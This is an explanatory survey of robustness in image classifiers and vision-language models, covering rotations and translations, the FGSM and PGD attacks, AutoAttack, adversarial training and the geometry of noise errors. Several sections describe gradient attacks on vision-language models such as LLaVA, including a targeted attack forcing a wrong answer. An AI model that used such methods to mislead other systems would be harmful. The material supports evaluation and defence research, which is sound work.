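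| Share of images changed by a one-pixel move | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, worst move | 37.6% | 43.0% | 53.7% |
| Nearest neighbour, random move | 15.2% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| Predicted label, worst move | 6.6% | 14.6% | 13.6% |
| Predicted label, random move | 2.4% | 5.6% | 5.5% |

Among 1,300 photographs of golf balls, several may be almost equally close to a new one, so a tiny change in the numbers can reorder them. The bottom row is the fairest measure for ordinary classification. DINOv2's rate there is 2.4%, less than half of ResNet-50's, while OpenCLIP does no better than ResNet-50 despite its very large training set. The top row matters more for applications that use the representation directly, such as image search.

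### Random movements and the worst movement

Shifting an image by a few pixels and rotating it by a few degrees do far more harm together. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and translations of up to about 10% of the image size (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet). They measured accuracy under one random combination of rotation and translation per image, then under the worst of 775 combinations on a grid of 31 angles and 5 × 5 translations. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly at every point of the grid.

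| Test set | Unaltered | Random movement | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

On MNIST, a random movement leads to an error only about 6% of the time, but three quarters of the digits are misclassified under at least one of the 775 movements on the grid. If each movement had an independent 6% chance of causing an error, practically every digit would be misclassified at least once. Since 26% never are, the errors must be concentrated on particular images. About a tenth of the digits that the network normally gets right are misclassified under at least a fifth of the movements.

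*Failing Loudly* draws the movements in its image-transformation shift at random, so the middle column is the relevant one, though the shift's medium and large settings go beyond 30 degrees. The last column applies when an attacker can choose how to move the image. Even a simple attack, trying ten random movements and keeping the worst, reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20%.

Engstrom and colleagues also tried a more sophisticated search, but it was much worse at finding errors. It adjusted the angle and translation over 200 steps, each time in the direction that most increased the network's loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). CIFAR-10 accuracy under this search was 63%, no lower than under a single random movement. The loss has many small peaks as the angle changes, and the search gets stuck on a nearby one. High accuracy under such a search alone is therefore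 weak evidence that a network is robust to rotation.

Rotations reduce accuracy more than translations do. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 75% under random rotations alone and 89% under random translations alone. One reason is that standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet includes randomly placed crops but no rotations. When the CIFAR-10 network was trained without those crops, its accuracy under random translations fell to 82%. The crops can't be the whole reason, because the MNIST network also did slightly worse on rotations, and its standard training included no crops.

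### Vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight vision-language models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. It used 49 kinds of image alteration, 42 of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. One of its two question sets, MMBench, asks multiple-choice questions about pictures. The nine models in the main comparison answered 85% to 91% of these correctly with unaltered images, and their accuracy was about 47 percentage points lower with no image. The table gives the average drop in MMBench accuracy for those nine models.

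| Alteration | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Upsampling, factor 6 | about 31 |
| Elastic stretching, strongest | about 25 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 |
| Shot noise, strongest | about 8.5 |
| Glass blur, weakest | 8.1 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 |
| Gaussian noise, weakest | about 0 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models handle meaning well but are fragile to spatial changes, and that how bad an image looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for them. The losses from stretching and weak glass blur, which would hardly bother a person, support this. The evidence for plain rotation is weaker. Only upsampling, elastic stretching and zoom blur did more harm than the vertical flip, so rotation at its strongest setting (30 degrees) must have lowered scores by less than 10.3 points on average. The same rotation lowered Molmo2-8B's score on MMMU-Pro, the other question set, by 3.4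 points.

The comparison with noise also needs care because the strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark has σ = 0.10 on a 0–1 scale, barely above ImageNet-C's mildest level. The shot noise is harsher, and the Qwen family loses about 5 points under it while the Gemma family loses about 13. Flips can change the right answer. For example, if a question asks what is to the left of the lamp, mirroring the picture makes the old answer wrong.

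The upsampling result is the strangest. Enlarging a picture sixfold removes no information but caused a loss of 31 points, while shrinking it to 15% of its size removes a lot and caused a loss of only 5 to 10 points. Saxena and colleagues attribute the upsampling loss to interpolation artifacts. A loss this large would be easier to understand if the program had cropped the enlarged picture back to its original size, leaving 1/36 of the scene, so the code is worth checking before reading much into this number.

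In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models how far a photograph had been rotated. They rotated photographs by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees anticlockwise and offered the four angles as choices. The table shows results on the 50 photographs given to both people and the strongest models.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
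| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

GPT-5's two sideways scores add up to 100%, as you would expect if the model always notices when a picture is on its side and then guesses the direction. GPT-4o confused the two directions for about half of the sideways photographs in a larger set. These are 2025 models, so the figures don't describe the strongest models of late 2026.

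A model can score low on this test and still recognize rotated objects. A classifier that ignored rotation completely would get 25%, because it would have discarded the information needed to answer. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) used a similar task, in which nine open models had to predict what an image would show after a 180-degree turn. All did poorly, and most also had difficulty picking the turned image out of four candidates. These are failures of spatial reasoning, and they provide little evidence about accuracy on tilted photographs.

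### Which remedies work?

The obvious remedy is augmentation, adding randomly moved images to the training data. It works well against random movements, raising the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 61% to 91%. Against the worst-case movement of each image, augmentation raised accuracy from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10 but only from 31% to 33% on ImageNet, where accuracy on clean images fell by 10 points.

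Training on the worst of ten random movements for each image did better, bringing worst-case ImageNet accuracy to 53% with no loss of clean accuracy, though it took roughly six times as much computation. Engstrom and colleagues then added majority voting, in which the network labels several slightly moved copies of the test image and the most common label becomes the prediction. The two methods together reached 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Voting alone lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 93% to 80%, presumably because the extra movements produce more images that the network misclassifies.

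Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty for changing the output when the image moves. In the version shown here, training minimizes

loss(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x)),

where x is the original image and x′ is whichever of ten random movements changes the network's output most. D measures the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The table compares this on CIFAR-10 with augmentation and with a network whose filters have symmetry built in. All worst-case figures use the same 775-point grid.

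| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random movements | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Random movements plus penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Worst of ten | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst of ten plus penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Built-in symmetry, standard training | 93.4% | 16.9% |
| Built-in symmetry, random movements | 93.1% | 71.6% |

The penalty gives the most benefit for the computation it requires. Adding it to training on plain random movements works slightly better than training on the worst of ten, and takes much less computation. The margins may be slightly overstated because Yang and colleagues chose λ by worst-case accuracy on the test set, but they report that a wide range of values beat the methods without a penalty.

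The built-in symmetry covers 90-degree rotations, mirror images and translations, but does not guarantee robustness to a 20-degree rotation. This helps explain the network's disappointing result without rotated training images. When trained on rotated images, the same network does reasonably well and has the highest clean accuracy of any entry in the table with worst-case accuracy above 70%.

The penalty lowered clean accuracy by nearly 2 points on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised clean accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1%. House numbers already appear at various tilts, so learning to ignore tilt also helps with the ordinary test images. Yang and colleagues prove that robustness to such movements need not reduce clean accuracy if data is unlimited and the movements don't change the labels.

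All training remedies help mainly on images like those the network was trained on. The border experiments suggested this, and Azulay and Weiss found the same on CIFAR-10, where augmentation reduced sensitivity to one-pixel translations mainly for images made by the same procedure as the training images.

Changes to the architecture can work better for translation. Azulay and Weiss trained a small CIFAR-10 network without any downsampling, and it was perfectly invariant to translation, even at image sizes it had never seen. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to the same design with downsampling, but this approach takes too much computation to be practical for large images. Blurring before each downsampling step takes less computation but is less effective. With blurring, moving a small picture on a black background by one pixel still changed the network's answer about 15% of the time.

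VGG-16's final layers also make it sensitive to translation, because they give each position in the image its own weights. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replaced most of those layers with averages over all positions. On 160 ImageNet classes, with movements of up to 50 pixels, the average loss of accuracy fell from 9 points to 6, and mean accuracy rose from 64% to 66%. In a smaller experiment with MNIST, accuracy still peaked whenever the digit moved by a multiple of the downsampling step. The change isn't meant to help with rotation, and accuracy still fell steadily as the angle grew to 20 degrees.

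Shifman and Weiss offer a remedy that needs no retraining. A program scores every 140 × 140 window of a 224 × 224 image with a fixed formula and gives the network only the highest-scoring window. When the scene moves by a pixel, the same window usually wins again, so the network receives exactly the same input. The formula doesn't have to find the object, and even a random filter will do, as long as it always gives the same window the same score. The method can fail only when the winning window is near the edge, where the movement may cut it off or let in a better one. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that some movement of up to Δ pixels changes the output is at most

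1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²,

where n is the width of the image and k the width of the window. For one-pixel moves and these sizes, that is 9%.

For DINOv2, the method reduced the share of images whose nearest neighbour changed under the worst one-pixel move from 38% to 5%. It also lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%, because the network receives less of each picture. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, lost 4.5 points of accuracy. The method covers only translations by whole pixels, and it is less effective against larger moves. With moves of up to 9 pixels, DINOv2's nearest neighbour still changed for 37% of images.

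## What makes an adversarial input different from a random change?

An adversarial change differs from random noise mainly in its direction. Noise raises some pixel values and lowers others independently of the classifier, so its effects on the output largely cancel. An adversary calculates whether to raise or lower each pixel value to make an error more likely, so thousands of tiny effects add up. A change fainter than ordinary camera noise can therefore cause errors in a network that handles that noise well.

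### Budgets and norms

Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Suppose a classifier picks the class with the highest score and correctly labels an image x as class c. An image z is an adversarial example for that classifier at x if the classifier labels z as a class other than c, z is at most a distance ε from x, and all of z's pixel values are legal.

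The distance is usually one of two norms of the change r = z − x:

‖r‖∞ = max |rᵢ| and ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²).

A budget in the ℓ∞ norm, or maximum norm, limits the change to each pixel value separately. A budget in the ℓ2 norm limits the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, so an adversary can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, enough to move one value by half its range or all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each. A change that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget on every value has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget.

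These budgets are small compared with the noise in corruption benchmarks. The usual ImageNet budget is 4/255, whereas ImageNet-C's mildest noise setting moves about 69% of pixel values by more than 8/255 (ignoring clipping). MNIST's budget is much larger, at 0.3, because its high-contrast digits remain readable. Budgets have a natural ceiling because, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an adversary who can move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

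Budgets can also be unrealistically small. If Bar-Shalom and colleagues' pixels run from 0 to 1, their largest budget, 0.0005, is about an eighth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so saving the images in that format would erase the change.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest widely used attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For a small change r, a linear approximation of the training loss L gives

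L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value i. Together these slopes form the gradient, ∇L. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary can choose each rᵢ separately between −ε and ε. The best choice is ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative, so

r = ε · sign(∇L).

The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Under an ℓ2 budget, the same reasoning gives r = ε∇L/‖∇L‖₂, which changes pixels with steeper slopes more.

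Computing the gradient takes about as much work as one training step on the image. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, but FGSM keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple one-layer classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

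### A linear example with 3,072 inputs

Suppose a classifier computes one score from a CIFAR-10 image, s = w₁x₁ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂, and decides by whether s is above a threshold. Some of the weights are +w and the rest are −w. Every pixel value then changes by 0.01, about 2.5 brightness steps.

If the adversary gives each change the same sign as its weight, every change raises the score by 0.01w, for a total of 3,072 × 0.01w = 30.72w.

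If the signs are random instead, the average effect is zero. The variances add, so the standard deviation of the effect is √3,072 × 0.01w, or about 0.55w. The aligned change therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.55 to typically move the score as far as the aligned change does, well above the 0.38 used in ImageNet-C's harshest setting.

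The ratio is √n for n inputs when the weights are equal in size. It is lower when the weights are unequal, for example about 44 instead of 55 if they follow a normal distribution. It grows with resolution and can reach 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

This also explains why random noise makes poor practice for resisting an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their MNIST network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and it still got 86.2% of FGSM images wrong, compared with 89.4% without the noise. (Errors in noise and adversarial errors do have a geometric link, through the distance from an image to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes.)

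Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the example applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version fall in different regions, and that the network was significantly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

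That result rules out the strict version of the explanation, in which the network is linear all the way from the image to its altered copy. It doesn't rule out the main idea, because the gradient can point in a harmful direction even if it predicts the size of the harm badly. The vulnerability also doesn't require nonlinearity. A purely linear classifier that distinguished threes from sevens with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of FGSM images.

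### Projected gradient descent

FGSM measures the slopes once, at the original image, and then takes the largest step it can. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures the slopes again after each:

1. Start at the original image x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
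4. Bring any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit, and clip it to the legal range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

Each iteration computes x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾))), where Π is the projection in step 4. For an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer than that.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 brightness levels and a step size α of 2. A pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. FGSM moves it directly to 92 or 108. PGD reaches 108 in four steps if the slope of the loss stays positive, but reverses direction if changes elsewhere in the picture reverse the slope.

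A search like this could get stuck, as Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search did on rotations. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but nearly all reached a similar loss. PGD likely fared better because it can adjust all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, while a search over rotations and translations can adjust only three. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

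### Each model gets its own test set

Adversarial shift is unusual among distribution shifts because the distribution of altered images depends on the classifier and the attack. Two models tested on nominally the same benchmark at ε = 8/255 therefore receive different images.

The alternative is to make the adversarial images using one model and test every model on them. All models then face the same test, but it is usually a much easier one. The table shows how one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues performed on images from different sources, all made with the same limit on the size of the change.

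| How the test images were made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| FGSM on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on a copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

The network appears almost unaffected by adversarial images made using the ordinary copy, but it misclassifies more than half of those made using the network itself. Tests with reused images therefore partly measure how much a model resembles the one used to make them, and a ranking based on them can place an unusual model above a robust one.

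Attackers of commercial models often have to reuse images made to fool other models, because computing gradients requires access to the network's weights. One example is Attack-Bard, a set of images altered to mislead Google's Bard chatbot. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, cite earlier results in which these images caused errors 46% of the time in a vision version of OpenAI's o1. Letting the model reason for longer lowered the error rate only to 39%. An attack computed on o1 itself would probably have caused more errors.

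### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change the adversary is allowed to make. Researchers can't try every change, so they run an attack and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed a change that would have caused an error. In the table above, switching from FGSM to 20-step PGD lowers the measured robust accuracy of the same network by 10 points.

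The one-step FGSM in *Failing Loudly* was reasonable for a study of shift detection, and Rabanser and colleagues say that their method is not a defence against worst-case attacks. FGSM does a lot of damage to an undefended network, cutting the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4% with ε = 0.3. But we can't use the adversarial condition in *Failing Loudly* to judge how robust a classifier is, especially one with a defence.

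Some defences also disable the attack without making the network more robust. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks towards zero as the probability the network gives the correct class approaches 1. If the two leading classes have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 73% and 27%. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 changes no decisions, but the computer then rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient becomes zero, so PGD cannot use it to choose how to change the image.

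Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such failures without any tuning by hand. It runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- **APGD on the usual loss** is a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls, and resumes from the best image so far.
- **APGD on a rescaled loss** divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between other scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
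- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and uses no gradients, only the network's output scores.

Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. The table gives robust accuracy for four CIFAR-10 networks, with budgets at or very close to 8/255.

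| Network | Clean | Originally reported | APGD, usual loss | APGD, rescaled loss | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Defence from 2019 | 92.8% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Another from 2019 | 81.3% | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Defence from 2020 | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

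The three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' network, which supports their conjecture about PGD, at least for that network. The other rows show why one attack is not enough. In the third row, attacking the usual loss lowers accuracy by less than 2 points, while attacking the rescaled loss halves it. In the last row, FAB fails completely, and random search works better than every gradient-based attack.

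AutoAttack is the same for every model, so someone can build a defence that happens to defeat it. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies the defence and designs an attack against it. For example, if a network adds random noise to its own calculations, each gradient is partly random, so the attacker averages many of them. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step against such defences, and one defence's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. They describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

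### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is to train on adversarial images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + r, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and the average runs over training images x with labels y. The inner maximum is an attack, and PGD finds an approximate answer. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. The attack has to run again for each batch because the weights keep changing. With seven PGD steps, each image needs about eight gradient computations instead of one.

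Training against a weaker attack takes less computation but is less reliable. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images. But when Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large budget, the network learned to recognize only the narrow set of images that FGSM makes. It did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD.

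PGD training made a CIFAR-10 network far more robust but lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. One reason for the drop is that a robust classifier needs more complicated boundaries between classes. An ordinary classifier only has to get each training image right, while a robust one has to give the same answer throughout a 3,072-dimensional box around each image. Small networks failed at this and gave every image the same label. The network may also have to ignore faint patterns that help on clean photographs if an adversary can reverse them within the perturbation budget.

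Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on clean images. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, it cut the error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Models already classify nearly all MNIST digits correctly without it, and the classes stay distinct even after fairly large changes to the images.

### RobustBench scores and their cost

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard with that of ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust network in each of the four tracks. Its last column gives the average loss in clean accuracy across the networks for which Bunzel found a published figure for an ordinary network with the same architecture.

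| Track | Best network, clean | Best network, robust | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

Networks have become much more robust since the early defences. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.0% under AutoAttack in the first track, and the one ImageNet network in Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ comparison scored 27.6%, compared with 63.4% on unaltered images. But changes of at most 4 brightness steps still make the best ImageNet network on the leaderboard misclassify about a fifth of the photographs it normally gets right. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the figure is about 40%.

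The losses in the last column are approximate. Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published papers and code collections, so the networks compared differ in training method as well as defence. For many ImageNet architectures he deliberately used figures from the original training recipe, although improved recipes exist. Some of the robust networks had extra training data. Both could make the accuracy lost to robustness look smaller than it is, and they may explain why one robust ImageNet network appears to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points.

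The gaps are much larger when the comparison is with the best ordinary network of any design. The most robust ImageNet network is 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary one, and the most robust CIFAR-100 network is about 21 points less accurate. These gaps show how much accuracy one loses by choosing the robust model, but they combine the effect of adversarial training with differences in size, data and design.

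The newest network in Bunzel's data dates from 2024, so the leaderboard provides little evidence about 2026 models. General progress in computer vision doesn't guarantee better results on it.

### Does more training data help?

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled images that a model gets wrong after they are altered, fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data.

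Larger training sets usually go with larger models, however, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters).

Here a tenfold increase in data lowers the attack success rate by less than half a point, while a tenfold increase in model size lowers it by about 12.5 points. Going from the smallest training set to the largest would lower the rate by about 13 points in the simple fit, but by only 2 with model size held fixed. The best model, the largest DINOv2, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had a success rate of 10.3%. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data had slightly higher rates.

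The alterations in Zimmerli and colleagues' study were random changes of colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the image, pasted objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions and artistic versions of the classes. None has a perturbation budget or uses a model's gradients, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, despite the paper's title. The study is good evidence about unfamiliar-looking images, but its trends may not hold for PGD, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

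### Captions and answers under attack

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026) gives more direct evidence on web-scale training. The researchers attacked versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model that passes an image through a vision encoder, normally CLIP, and feeds the result to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The attack is the same in principle as for a classifier, but the loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce the correct caption or answer.

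The study used 500 images from each of two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. Captions receive a CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The table shows average scores on clean images and under the strongest attack, with a budget of 8/255.

| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
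|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| CLIP, adversarially fine-tuned (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Smaller transformer, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| CLIP-style, adversarially trained on web data | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Ordinary training on hundreds of millions of web images gave standard CLIP no useful protection. Adversarial training on web images and captions helped a lot, and lowered caption score by only about 4 points and accuracy by 3 points on clean images. Malik and colleagues conclude that combining images with text is critical and that scale alone isn't enough. The claim about text is less certain than the claim about scale, because the ImageNet encoder is also smaller and had far less data. A fair test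 would compare encoders of the same size trained adversarially on the same images, with and without the captions.

Adversarial training of LLaVA with a standard CLIP encoder lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left scores under the strongest attack at zero. By default, this stage adjusts the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder, but not the encoder itself. The attack had probably already distorted the encoder's output before it reached the parts that could adapt.

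Adding random noise to each incoming image was a partial remedy. It raised the standard model's near-zero scores to levels comparable with those of the robust models, with little loss on clean images, and it worked even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies. Noise apparently disrupts the carefully aligned change more than the picture itself, since it raised the similarity between CLIP's features for an attacked image and for the original from 0.53 to 0.71. Malik and colleagues warn that it doesn't protect against fully adaptive attackers who know the whole system.

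McDonald and colleagues report a similar ranking for three LLaVA models at a budget of 4/255. Averaged over two captioning and two question-answering datasets, the standard model scored 1.0 and one with a fine-tuned encoder scored 20.1. A third model, trained adversarially both at web scale and during later instruction training, scored 61.5. They also used PGD to try to make each model answer "Cube" when asked the shape of a football. For the standard model, the successful change looked like faint noise and the ball stayed round. To fool the most robust model, the attack had to give the ball the flat sides and corners of a cube.

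## How are errors in noise related to adversarial errors?

If a classifier mislabels even 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph, it probably has an adversarial error very close to the original. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* and concluded that adversarial errors are about as close to images as one would expect from error rates in noise. Because of the same geometry, high accuracy in noise can be used to prove that no small change to an image will alter a classifier's answer.

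### The distance to a flat boundary

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The altered versions of the image that the classifier gets wrong form a region of this space called the error set. If the boundary of this region is flat, as it would be for a linear classifier with two classes, and lies at a distance d from the clean image, then a noisy copy is an error when the noise moves it more than d towards the boundary, regardless of any movement parallel to the boundary.

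Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, so its component towards the boundary follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies that are errors is therefore

μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 pixel values. With σ = 0.1 on the 0–1 scale and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A typical noise vector has length σ√n, which is 0.1 × 388, or about 39. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 167 times as far from the photograph as the nearest error is. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the photograph, would move each pixel value by less than a sixth of a brightness step.

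The gap between random and aligned changes grows with the number of pixel values, as in the linear example with 3,072 inputs. With only three pixel values, the typical noise length would be 0.17, shorter than the distance of 0.23 to the nearest error.

Reducing the error rate in noise also moves the boundary surprisingly little. Cutting the error rate μ from 1% to 0.01% moves a flat boundary from 2.3σ to only 3.7σ from the image. Even after Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise, about 40% of the test images still had an error rate of at least 0.1% at σ = 0.1. By the formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31, well inside the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

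### Error sets of any shape

Real boundaries can curve. For an error set of any shape, Ford and colleagues used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the theorem that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest possible fence. Take any error set that contains a share μ of the noisy copies, and expand it by a distance r in every direction. The inequality guarantees that the expanded set contains at least as many noisy copies as it would if the original boundary were flat. That share is

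Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ),

which reaches one half when r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. In the example above, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, even though the classifier labels 99% of them correctly.

The limit applies to noisy copies, and the clean image could be much further from an error. For example, a classifier could be right about every image within 38.96 of the clean photograph and wrong about every image beyond that. The lengths of the noise vectors have a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so this classifier would also get about 1% of the noisy copies wrong. The median noisy copy would be 0.16 from an error, compared with 38.96 for the clean photograph.

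So the theorem alone doesn't explain why clean photographs have adversarial versions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) had earlier proved a bound on the average distance to an error in terms of the ordinary error rate, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, but only for a simple artificial dataset. Nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of real photographs, but the distribution of Gaussian noise around one photograph is known exactly, so the later argument can use real images.

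### How flat are real boundaries?

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to the predicted 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

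This is good evidence that boundaries are roughly flat at this scale, though the plots don't show all the variation. Each point is the median of 50 images, and the search stopped at a distance of 1. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter.

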